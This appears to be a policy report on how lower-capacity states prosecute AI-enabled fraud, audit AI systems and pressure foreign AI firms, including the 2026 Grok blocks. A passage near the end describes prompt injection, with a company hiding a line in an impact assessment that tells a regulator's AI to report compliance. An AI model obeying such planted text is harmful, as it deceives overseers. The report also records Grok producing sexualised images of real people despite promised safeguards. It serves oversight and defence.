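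If the case gets to court, the prosecutor has to choose a charge. In *The Accountability Gap*, Pytlak, Weatherby and Scoggin (2026) found that states apply their cybercrime, anti-trafficking and money-laundering laws to scams unevenly, and that criminal networks exploit the gaps between jurisdictions. Witnesses can also be hard to reach. In Southeast Asia, some of the people who typed the scam messages were themselves trafficking victims, who came from at least 66 countries according to a UN estimate that Lucente cites. Once they go home, a court may need another government's help to hear their testimony.

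The most likely result in Kampala is a conviction of the mule or no conviction at all. Only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a court decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), which attributes this to the difficulty of getting evidence from other countries.

### How much of the delay is foreign

In INTERPOL's survey of African police, 89 per cent of respondents, or about 32 of 36 countries, named problems with cross-border cooperation as the most significant barrier to successful investigations, and 72 per cent reported slow data exchange between agencies.

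The second figure may not concern foreign agencies, because the agencies could be a police force and a telecom regulator in the same country. Only half of the countries reported significant challenges in cases across several jurisdictions, which is hard to reconcile with the 89 per cent unless the questions differed a lot. Police may also find it easier to blame another country than their own courts. Lucente calls evidence and cross-border cooperation the "binding constraint" worldwide, but that review draws partly on INTERPOL's publications, so its support is not fully independent.

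In the Kampala case, the first two court orders are entirely domestic. Uganda could speed them up with standard forms and a judge on call, without signing a treaty. Cooperation with companies may also need attention, since only 44 per cent of countries in the survey reported that it had improved, down from 89 per cent. The law seems to worry police less. Sixty-one per cent rated their legal frameworks satisfactory or better, although 31 per cent wanted urgent reform, particularly on preserving evidence and obtaining data from abroad.

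### Three routes to evidence abroad

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. An investigator in Kampala who needs data from a US company drafts a request, which typically passes through prosecutors and a ministry to the US Department of Justice. If lawyers there find it complete, they take it to an American judge, who can order the company to produce the data. The data then goes back the same way.

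The judge needs probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime before ordering the release of message content. An officer who has never written such a request will probably leave something out and have to start again. The procedure's great advantage is that the evidence arrives with a clear record of where it came from.

The Budapest Convention speeds up the start of this process. Each party must run a 24-hour contact point, which police abroad can ask to have data preserved before a company deletes it. Preservation lasts at least 60 days, but the investigator normally still needs a formal request to get the data. The convention covers electronic evidence of any crime.

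By July 2026 the convention had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe. Two more countries, Ireland and South Africa, had signed without becoming parties, and 13 had invitations to join. A government that did not help negotiate the treaty must show that it has suitable laws or is preparing them, and the existing parties must agree to invite it.

Thirteen of the parties are African, but INTERPOL reports that their contact points work inconsistently. Staffing is one plausible reason. Keeping one desk open for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave, and many African cybercrime units have fewer than ten. Having a duty officer on call by phone is cheaper than staffing a desk around the clock.

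A second protocol to the convention would let police directly order a foreign provider to identify an account holder. That would help greatly in cases like the Kampala one, because the investigator first needs a name. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe counts 52 signatures but only three ratifications, by Hungary, Japan and Serbia.

The third route, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, is open to every state without an invitation. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. It sets standards for collecting and sharing electronic evidence and provides for its own round-the-clock network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*. States can sign until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office.

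Investigators cannot yet use the UN Cybercrime Convention because it has not entered into force. It needs 40 ratifications, and by early December 2026 only three countries had ratified it, although 96 had signed (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Their terms, listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, show how uneven cooperation could be. Qatar excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, online grooming and intimate images shared without consent, which cover some of the worst uses of image generators. Vietnam declared that the convention does not apply directly in its law and that it will cooperate based on reciprocity and agreements with other states.

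The table shows where some countries stood in mid-2026.

| Country | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Party | Signed |
| Colombia | Party | Signed |
| Kenya | Invited to join | Not signed |
| Nigeria | Party | Signed |
| Philippines | Party | Signed |
| South Africa | Signed, not a party | Signed |
| Uganda | Neither party nor invited | Signed |
| United States | Party | Not signed |
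| Vietnam | Neither party nor invited | Ratified |

Neither convention includes both Uganda and the United States. The UN treaty will not change that unless it enters into force and both countries join it. This is a serious limitation because many of the large platforms and AI companies are American.

Brazilian authorities can also request data directly from providers based abroad, even when the servers are outside Brazil, according to the law firm BMA. In 2017 a federation of technology companies asked Brazil's Supreme Court to uphold the rules on mutual legal assistance, hoping to make investigators go through foreign authorities first. In 2023 the court upheld those rules but allowed direct requests too.

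Companies have good reason to answer Brazil because it is a large market, but Uganda has less bargaining power. American law also generally forbids companies to give the content of messages directly to foreign police, unless an agreement between the two governments allows it.

These treaties would help an AI regulator much less than they help police, because they cover criminal cases, and a missing test report or an unfair credit score is usually an administrative breach. If the Philippine authorities wanted a foreign developer's test results, their best approach would be to require the lender to obtain them by contract before using the model and to keep copies in Manila. They could then demand the documents from the lender, which is within their reach.

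### The human rights dispute

Critics of the UN convention fear that governments will use it against dissidents. It lets states request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and each state sets its own sentences. Cyber libel in the Philippines can carry up to eight years, so it would qualify. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, warn that the convention will directly affect privacy, free expression and due process, because it will shape domestic police powers as well as requests to other states.

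They also worry about who will be able to monitor the convention. In January 2026 states failed to agree on what role outside groups should have at meetings of the convention's parties. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which would make it hard for a human rights group to report that a named government had misused a request.

The UN convention has safeguards against abuse. It rules out any interpretation that permits the suppression of human rights. A state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law. The convention's evidence rules are also narrower than the Budapest Convention's, which cover less serious crimes too. These safeguards are good when a request goes to a country with independent courts, but much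 weaker when two governments want to silence the same critic, because neither will refuse.

States are already discussing a supplementary protocol, with a meeting due in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla report that China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, offences involving historical content, and any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computer systems.

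The European Union wants evidence of a gap before states add offences, and wants any new ones to be narrow. The UK would also ask whether other treaties already cover the conduct. Norway objects to new offences where technology does not materially change the underlying act, and New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. The cautious side has the better case, because police who cannot get a bank record or a login address gain little from new offences.

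### Proving that AI made something

The Chinese proposal would make the use of AI part of the offence, so prosecutors would have to prove it, which they don't have to do in an ordinary fraud case. The prosecution in Kampala has to show that someone lied to get money, that the shopkeeper paid because of the lie, and that the defendant knowingly took part. The public figure can testify that he never endorsed the scheme. The charge is the same whether the fraudsters used a model, an actor or careful editing. The UN convention is also technology-neutral, as Anjum and Abdalla point out, and the use of AI does not automatically make an act a new kind of crime.

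Proof of AI use can still strengthen the case. If the fraudster made the video with a commercial service, the account may contain a name, payment card details and the typed instructions, which would tie a suspect to the planning. If the fraudster ran a model on a laptop, the laptop may hold the only records, so police would learn more by seizing it than by writing to AI companies.

Prosecutors need to prove that content was made with AI when the law specifically covers such content, for example by requiring a label on it. When a defendant claims that a genuine recording is a deepfake, they may instead have to show that it is real, preferably with the original file, the device that made it and a witness who was there. Detection software is weak evidence in both cases, because its accuracy can fall on content from AI tools it was not trained on and on clips that a messaging app has compressed.

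INTERPOL considers telling real from synthetic media a fundamental skill for investigators and reports that most frontline officers have no training in it. The skill would help them warn the public quickly or judge whether a kidnapper's recording is real. But for fraud prosecutions, training in how to preserve accounts and write data requests would probably help more.

Cases under an AI law differ because the regulator normally has to show that the company used an AI system. The lender in Manila might claim that its staff make every decision and that the software only sorts the files. The regulator could test that claim against the supplier's contract, the invoices and the approval logs. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by requiring lenders to explain any automated refusal, whether or not the software counts as AI.

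## Testing an AI system

Contracts and approval logs may prove that the lender in Manila uses a scoring model, but someone has to examine the model or its results to find out whether it treats applicants fairly. Some examinations need only a careful reader, while others need a laboratory that few countries have. Regulators can check many of the duties that lower-capacity states are writing into law with the cheaper examinations.

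The table lists five kinds of examination from least to most expensive. The staff numbers and times in the first four rows are rough estimates for one system about as complex as the lender's.

| Examination | Staff | Time | Access and equipment | Rules it can enforce alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | An inspector who knows the sector, with a lawyer's help | Days | The company's files and an ordinary computer | Duties to register, to write an impact assessment, or to tell people that a model scored them |
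| Black-box test | One or two people, one of whom can write a short program | One to four weeks | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes for a fee | Bans on defined outputs, or on using a particular fact such as home district |
| Analysis of outcome records | A statistician and an inspector | One to three months | Records of decisions and of what happened afterwards, with secure storage | Numerical standards of accuracy or fairness |
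| Inspection of data and code | Two to five specialists in databases, software and machine learning | Three months to a year | Copies of the data and code, and secure computers that can run them | Limits on whose data a system may use, and duties on training data and security |
| Evaluation for dangerous abilities | A few dozen specialists | Continuous, because developers keep releasing models | Early access to the model and a large computing budget | Duties on developers of the most capable models |

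### What documents reveal

An inspector can find a serious fault in a system's file before anyone tests the system. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a Latin American government's model that scores children every month for the risk that someone is violating their rights. Its developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and test data, but the government scores them anyway. An inspector who knows no machine learning could compare the ages in the development report with those on the monthly list and ask why they differ.

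Outsiders can do similar work if a government publishes its method. The Argentine province of Salta used a system to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed it from the published methodology, without needing the province's cooperation, and found contamination in the training data and bias in the database. Contamination usually means that some of the records used to test a model were also used to train it, so the test results are better than they would be for new people.

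The company or ministry under examination writes its own documents, so it can leave out unfavorable results. A lender, for example, can truthfully report that its model performed well on average without mentioning the district where it performed badly.

### Black-box tests

A black-box test feeds inputs to a system and records the outputs, without access to its code. To check whether the lender breaks a ban on scoring people by home district, a tester could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the district. A scoring model normally gives the same answer to the same application, so even one pair with different results shows that the district affected the decision. More pairs would show how often the district changes the result. The regulator would need either legal permission to submit applications for invented people or a test copy of the model, because a real application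 triggers identity checks.

Proving that a system does not break a rule is harder than proving that it does. Suppose a mobile-money company's chatbot must never ask customers for their PIN. Testers send it 300 randomly chosen customer questions, and it never asks for one. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A chatbot that failed at least that often would pass the test less than one time in 20, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For any number of trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

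The result depends on several assumptions:

- The questions are a random sample of what customers really ask.
- Each trial is independent of the others.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The chatbot behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use, and the company does not change it afterwards.

The last assumption often fails because companies update their models. The first is easy to violate by accident. For example, if just 30 of the 300 questions were in Cebuano, a major Philippine language, the test would show only that the failure rate in Cebuano is below about 10 per cent.

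A 1 per cent failure rate may also be far too high, since a chatbot that has a million conversations a month would ask for a PIN in 10,000 of them. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, they would learn little about how the chatbot responds to a fraudster who deliberately tries to make it misbehave, because a fraudster doesn't ask random questions. The regulator's job is much easier when the test does produce a failure, because one saved conversation can prove a breach of an outright ban.

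Galdon Clavell and Magaard count three academic black-box audits of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India. In all three, services that did well on Western test sets did much worse on Indian faces or voices. A regulator could repeat this kind of test for the cost of the queries and a good set of local photographs or recordings.

### Outcome records

Paired applications that differ only in the applicant's district can miss discrimination if the lender's model never receives the district but does receive something correlated with it, such as the type of phone. The model would then give both applications the same result. Records of real decisions would still show the gap between districts. If the lender has recorded which borrowers repaid, the records can also show whether the model's predictions came true.

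The best published example comes from Brazilian hospitals, where an AI system called Robot Laura uses vital signs such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation to warn staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit, meaning a structured, independent examination of a particular system with documented findings. Eticas, the organisation behind *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, carried out the audit. It interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed how the system handled personal data, and compared the model's predictions with patient outcomes in 2,874 hospital records.

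The model predicted far too many deaths in hospital. It predicted that 31.2 per cent of the men would die, when 17.4 per cent did, and that 26.2 per cent of the women would die, when 12.3 per cent did. The developers had intended this, because they preferred false alarms to missed patients. But the model was less accurate for younger women. Among patients aged 18 to 39, a warning was correct for 67.9 per cent of the men and only 39.3 per cent of the women. The model also missed women in this age group at 1.43 times the rate for the comparison group, above the auditors' limit of 1.25.

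The auditors recommended warning hospital staff about this, adjusting the model and publishing its error rates by group. A regulator could follow the same method with one statistician and free software. The evidence has limits, though. The developer supplied the records, which came from a single hospital. If about half of the patients were women, around 180 women died, and probably few of them were under 40, so a handful of cases could have changed the ratio for younger women a lot.

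If a legislature sets a numerical standard, the agency also has to check that companies measure themselves against it. New York City requires employers that use hiring software to publish yearly audits. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered did so, and those that did reported acceptable results. They add that software can pass such a test overall and still fail a particular group at one stage of hiring.

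### Accuracy when the harm is rare

A single accuracy figure can badly mislead an inspector when the thing a model predicts is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 children is at risk, and a model catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 children, the results would be:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,100 | 89,300 |
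| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model flags 10,700 children, of whom 800 (7.5 per cent) are at risk. The other 9,900 are false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many errors in a large group. The model is right for 89.9 per cent of all children. A useless model that flagged nobody would be right for 99 per cent, so a law that required only "90 per cent accuracy" would accept the useless model and reject the one that finds at-risk children. A better rule would set a minimum for the share of at-risk children the model flags and for the share of its flags that are correct.

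The child-welfare model that scores 16- and 17-year-olds has the same problem. It covers 3.9 million children and combines 280 variables from seven official sources. Eticas audited it in 2019 and 2020 for the responsible ministry, with broad access to the data. The model predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates them from their family, which happens to about 3 in every 1,000 children. The developers advertised an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, which means that if one compares a randomly chosen child who was later separated with one who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94 per cent of the time.

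That score doesn't measure how many warnings are correct. The system suggests alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest risk scores, a group that included 73 per cent of those later separated. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the system would flag 219 of them. But it would flag 5,000 children in total, so only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be correct, though that is nearly 15 times better than choosing children at random. Such a list might help an office decide which families to visit, but it would be very poor evidence for taking a child away.

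The auditors were more worried about the 27 per cent the model missed. They feared that a caseworker who heard "94 per cent accurate" would ignore a child without an alert. The right balance depends on what officials do with a warning, and an inspector has to learn that from the office that uses the model.

The auditors also tested five possible targets for the model. They found that the developers had chosen separation because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious abuse without the state ever separating them from their families. The model therefore identified children who resembled those separated in the past. It gave higher risk scores to Indigenous children even though the developers had excluded Indigenous status. Higher scores alone do not prove bias, since the real risk may differ between groups. But excluding Indigenous status made the gap harder to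 monitor, and the ministry could not investigate the gap once it had stopped recording it.

The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard released the findings six years later without naming the country. Outsiders cannot check their account, and the two do not know whether the ministry fixed anything.

### What investigators found in Buenos Aires

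In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began comparing faces from street cameras with photographs of wanted people. The rules allowed the police to search only for people a court had ordered them to find, who were on a national list of about 40,000. Two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court. In April 2022 a judge suspended it and ordered the Airport Security Police to seize and examine its data.

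The examiners' answers appear in the court's judgment of September 2022, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA*. A city official had told the court that nobody could add a person to the system by hand. The examiners found manual entries, including 84 labelled "INTERPOL". They also found that someone had permanently deleted 356 records by hand, so no one could check why the system had searched for those people. Officials said they had switched the system off in April 2020, but its records showed occasional use until that December. The city had also requested data from the national identity registry on about 7 million people, far more than were on the wanted list.

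The best-known finding is that the city searched for 15,459 people who were not on the list. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) repeats this number. The court reached it by adding 7,414 identity numbers from one file to 8,045 from another, so anyone in both files would have been counted twice. The true total could be as low as 8,045, which would still be a serious breach.

Most of this work was comparing database tables. The examiners did not test how accurately the software matched faces, and several of the wrongful stops in the judgment came from errors in the wanted list. For example, police stopped a man at a railway station because another person's warrant carried his identity number. A police unit with good database skills could therefore do this kind of examination without machine-learning specialists. The court ruled less than five months after the judge ordered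 the seizure.

The judge's order mattered as much as the examiners' skill. In July 2022 the city's highest court removed the judge from the case, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). By then the police had seized the data, and a second judge relied on their findings in September. She ruled that introducing the system was unconstitutional, mainly because the city had not assessed its impact on personal data or set up the oversight the law required. Documents alone were enough to show those failures. The city appealed and lost in April 2023, according to CELS (2023).

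The court would let the system restart only with proper oversight, and the two sides then disagreed about how to audit it. One proposal was a black-box test, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. ODIA's president called that inadequate for such a critical state system. He was right about the abuses the examiners had already found, because testing inputs and outputs would not reveal whom the police had searched for or which records they had deleted. But a black-box test could measure how often the software confuses two faces, which the court's examination had not done, so the city needs both the test and an examination of how police use the system.

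The ministry also suggested switching the system on and auditing it while it ran, but the ruling prohibited that. In February 2024 the court kept the suspension in place because the sides still had not agreed on a method, and the system had not restarted by the time of Amnesty International's 2026 report. Meanwhile, *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reported that several provinces were adopting similar systems. A court order against one city does not bind those provinces, so each new system may need its own examination.

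### How many audits there have been

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade, or 10 to 15 by their strictest definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented hundreds of algorithms in Latin America's public sectors alone.

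Eticas has an interest in this result. Its commercial arm sells audits, its nonprofit arm published the paper, and its own work makes up a large part of the record. The count also depends heavily on which audits and assessments qualify. Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and a Chilean university laboratory has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models. The headline figure supposedly covers assessments as well as audits, but it cannot include all of these, because they alone would take the total above 20.

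The count also leaves out confidential work, such as a central bank's review of a lender's model, so it is good evidence that the public can rarely read an independent examination of these systems, but weaker evidence that nobody examines them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage mainly on a lack of funders who require audits, and only partly on a lack of skill.

The 13 assessments with GIZ support the view that a useful check can be small. Project teams shared documents, data, code and models, and the assessors found something to fix in every system. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' names before any release. Such changes cost much less early on than once thousands of people use a system. But these teams had volunteered and were mostly still developing their systems,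 and a company that expects a fine will not be as open.

### When the auditor cannot get in

Amnesty International could not audit Samagra Vedika, a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, despite having money, time and technical staff. The system links records from many government databases to decide who qualifies for benefits. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software estimates whether two records belong to the same person. If officials accept weak matches, they catch more fraud but also wrongly list more poor families as owning other people's cars and houses.

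Telangana denied subsidised food to Maher Bee after an algorithm wrongly tagged her family as owning a car, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supports investigative journalism. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the state wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. A senior state official defended the system, saying that earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That may be true, but it does not show how often the software is wrong.

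When Amnesty International (2024) tried to examine a system used by an Indian state, officials refused requests for the code and data, saying that Posidex, the company that sold the state the underlying software, held rights over them. India's information law lets officials release trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but these officials did not consider whether it was. According to the Pulitzer Center, one reporter investigating Indian welfare algorithms never received the requested files, even after an appeal authority ordered their release.

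The researchers then planned a black-box test of EntityMatch, a general-purpose version of the matching software, which Posidex sold. They designed invented records to run through it, and could make them realistic because information requests had at least revealed how the state organised its data. But the software cost too much, and after a year the audit remained unfinished. Even a completed test would have left some doubt about Telangana's system, because EntityMatch is not identical to it.

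A regulator could overcome some of these obstacles without better engineers. The cheapest solution is a clause in the purchase contract that gives the state's auditors a test copy of the software, since a government has the most bargaining power before it signs. Legislation could have a similar effect. A bill published by Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025) would stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block audits ordered by the authorities. Vietnam's AI law is weaker on this point because it does not require companies to disclose their source code.

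An agency could also test the system without using the software at all. It could draw a random sample of 300 households that lost their benefits and send inspectors to check whether they own the car or house on file. Inspectors with no programming experience could do most of this work. If they could find nearly all of the families, the agency could estimate the share of wrongful exclusions to within about six percentage points. The state would then know whether it had to stop using the system, though not what caused the errors.

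### Testing the most capable models

Regulators cannot tell from visits and spreadsheets whether a new general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Testers need experts in those fields who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and engineers who can draw out the model's full abilities, because a weak test may miss an ability that a determined user would find. The best time to test is before release, but testing then requires the developer's cooperation or a law the developer has reason to obey.

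Several governments have set up AI safety institutes for this work. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the institutes have an average budget of US$10 million and a few dozen staff each. They do not break the figure down, so individual budgets may vary widely. US$10 million is about one and a half times the yearly budget of Kenya's whole data protection office, and would pay for about 12 of the 15-person units costed from that office's accounts. Kenya nevertheless belongs to the international network of these institutes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard place only one other member in the Global South: Singapore, which is rich.

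Most lower-capacity states would get little for that money. A small institute would mostly repeat tests that the larger institutes already run. It would also not help people whom a welfare model or a lender has wrongly rejected, since these institutes focus on the most capable models rather than on systems already in use.

A small state can contribute by testing models in its own languages. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that good test sets barely exist for most African languages. A few speakers of Luganda could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Luganda. This is an ordinary black-box test, but the large institutes may have no one who can judge the answers.

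### Using AI to test AI

Current AI models can write and run the code for many of these examinations. An inspector who understands the rule but cannot program could ask one to generate the paired loan applications, submit them to a test copy of the lender's model and tabulate the results. AI can also compare hundreds of impact assessments and find the ones that companies have copied from the same template. In a unit with four technical specialists, this could free a lot of their time for harder cases.

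In the chatbot example, a person who needs two minutes to read each conversation would take 10 hours to read 300 trials and 100 hours to read 3,000. An AI system could read all 3,000 quickly and flag any suspicious ones for a person to check. If it misses one failure in five and reports none in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.125 per cent. That increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the system's misses are random. If it cannot follow Cebuano slang, it may miss every failure of one kind. People who speak the language should therefore check a sample of the conversations that it did not flag.

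People in lower-capacity states have already begun to use such tools for public oversight. One of the 13 systems that Eticas assessed with GIZ is a Ugandan chatbot that summarises public-sector audit reports so that people can find the results and act on them. The chatbot shows that such a tool is feasible, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report whether it saved auditors time or led to more corrections.

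Another of the 13, a farming advice service in Kenya and India, shows a risk that regulators would also face. Its developers had carefully checked its answers against prepared questions, but they had no structured defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI system inside the text it reads. A company could hide a line in its impact assessment telling the regulator's AI to report that everything is in order. Regulators would also need to keep confidential records, such as the faces in the Buenos Aires database, away from outside AI services. They could run a model on their own computers, though this would require more equipment and somewhat reduce performance.

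AI tools could have written Amnesty International's invented records and analysed the results in days, but the researchers would still have been held up by their lack of access to the software. As the technical work gets easier, the legal power to demand a test copy and the decision records matters more, because a small team can do more with what it obtains. Free guidance also helps, such as Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025), which is for anyone investigating algorithms in the public sector. A regulator with modest skills and strong powers of access could now probably examine more systems than a skilled team that has to ask permission.

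## Making foreign companies comply

An agency can show that a model is unfair and still fail to change how anyone uses it. Philippine officials can put pressure on the lender in Manila because it has an office, a bank account and a licence in the country. The foreign company that built the lender's scoring model may have none of these there, so it can ignore a fine far more easily.

### The expected penalty

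A company that cared only about money would compare what it saves by breaking a rule with the fine it expects to pay. The expected fine is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, times the chance that the fine survives, times the size of the fine. A fine survives if the courts uphold it, the regulator does not bargain it away, and the company pays.

Suppose the developer saves US$2 million by not testing its model for discrimination. The law allows a fine of US$10 million, the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the breach, and a fine has a 30 per cent chance of being upheld. These numbers are invented. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.3 × US$10 million, or US$600,000, so the developer saves money by breaking the rule.

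| Change | Detection | Survival | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | US$10 million | US$0.6 million |
| Double the fine | 20% | 30% | US$20 million | US$1.2 million |
| Double the fine, and the company fights harder | 20% | 15% | US$20 million | US$0.6 million |
| Double detection and survival | 40% | 60% | US$10 million | US$2.4 million |

With the original probabilities, the fine would have to exceed US$33 million before the developer saved money by obeying. Legislators are often tempted to raise the maximum fine because doing so takes little effort, but a bigger fine also gives the company more reason to appeal, lobby or threaten to leave. If that halves the chance that the fine survives, doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Better detection and better-prepared cases take more work, but they don't give the company the same reason to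 fight.

Appeals also let a company delay payment. If the developer pays after five years and can earn 10 per cent a year on its money, an expected penalty of US$600,000 costs it about US$370,000 in today's money.

The calculation leaves out bad publicity, customer lawsuits, and the many companies that obey the law without working out whether it pays. It also describes fines better than orders to stop an activity, which can cost a company revenue from the first day.

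### The Grok blocks

In an access block, a government orders network operators to stop users in the country from reaching a service. The government doesn't need the company's cooperation or any of its assets, so a block is much more likely than a fine to take effect.

In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

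Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent warning notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and found their replies insufficient, Fortune (2026) reported. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed a day later, according to Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January, and the telecommunications regulator cut off access within 24 hours of the request, according to Mitra (2026).

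None of the three needed a new AI law. The Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* points out that they had already blocked sites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they had the legal powers and experience to act quickly.

| Country | Block began | Access restored | What the company promised | Basis for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
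| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for incidents | A letter from X, with checks to follow |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | "Additional preventive and security measures" | A meeting, and X's confirmation that the measures were in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Removal of image-manipulation features and exclusion of pornography | xAI's commitments and a technical assessment by government agencies |

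Some promises were much easier for officials to check than others. The developer told the Philippines' cybercrime coordinating center that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). An official could test that promise with one photograph and one request. Malaysia's regulator did not specify what measures X had taken, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), so outsiders had nothing specific to test.

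The Philippine government accepted a letter, but its technology ministry also cited a technical assessment led by the cybercrime center and the telecommunications regulator, according to *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions* (Darang, 2026). Indonesia promised continuous verification and threatened to block Grok again if it found violations, according to the state news agency ANTARA. It is unclear how much any of the three governments checked after restoring access.

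The best published check on Grok's safeguards is Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had lifted their blocks. The fall from 82 to 67 per cent could easily be chance, since samples this small would differ by that much about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused every request, so the safeguards the governments wanted were technically possible.

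The reporters were in the United States and Britain, and xAI had offered to modify Grok for the Philippine market, so these results do not show that xAI broke its promises in Southeast Asia. But someone in Manila could have repeated the test in an afternoon. Such a check was especially important because Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. The Philippine and Malaysian authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

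### How much the blocks achieved

Authorities outside the three countries also responded. By 6 January the European Commission had denounced Grok, and officials in France, India and Brazil had called for investigations, according to Fortune (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It could fine X up to 10 per cent of its qualifying global revenue and seek a court order blocking the site. California announced an investigation on 14 January, according to the German broadcaster DW.

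Later that day X announced its main concession. It would stop users from creating images of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal, according to AFP's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026). The announcement came four days after Indonesia's block and two days before the Philippine one, so the Philippine block cannot have caused it. Nobody outside the company can say how much the first two blocks contributed.

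The blocks probably affected how X and xAI treated the three governments more than they affected the product. xAI contacted the Philippine center, X's representatives met Malaysian officials, and X wrote to Indonesia's minister with a list of planned measures. British, Californian and European pressure probably did more to change the product, because those governments could threaten far more of the company's revenue.

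A case from Brazil is a clearer test of blocking, though it did not involve AI. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and appoint a legal representative. X obeyed the orders and paid its fines, even though richer states were not making the same demands. However, Brazil is one of X's larger markets, so the case is weaker evidence of what a small country could achieve.

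Blocks were faster than the richer states' legal cases. The European Commission's formal investigation, opened on 26 January, still had no outcome on 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared. Two US states sued Musk's companies only in late November, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

In the European case, the Commission has to decide whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, which is a harder question than whether Grok produces illegal images. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, so a ruling could affect how every large platform reports on its AI tools. The US administration is also pressing European regulators to enforce their platform law less strictly, and a smaller state would find such pressure much harder to resist.

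### The free-expression objection

Musk accused the British government of trying to stifle free speech before Ofcom had opened its investigation. That objection is much stronger against blocking a chatbot, because a block also stops people from using it for lawful purposes such as homework, translation and political argument. A ministry may be able to impose a block before any judge hears the case, and it can use the same power against a service the president dislikes.

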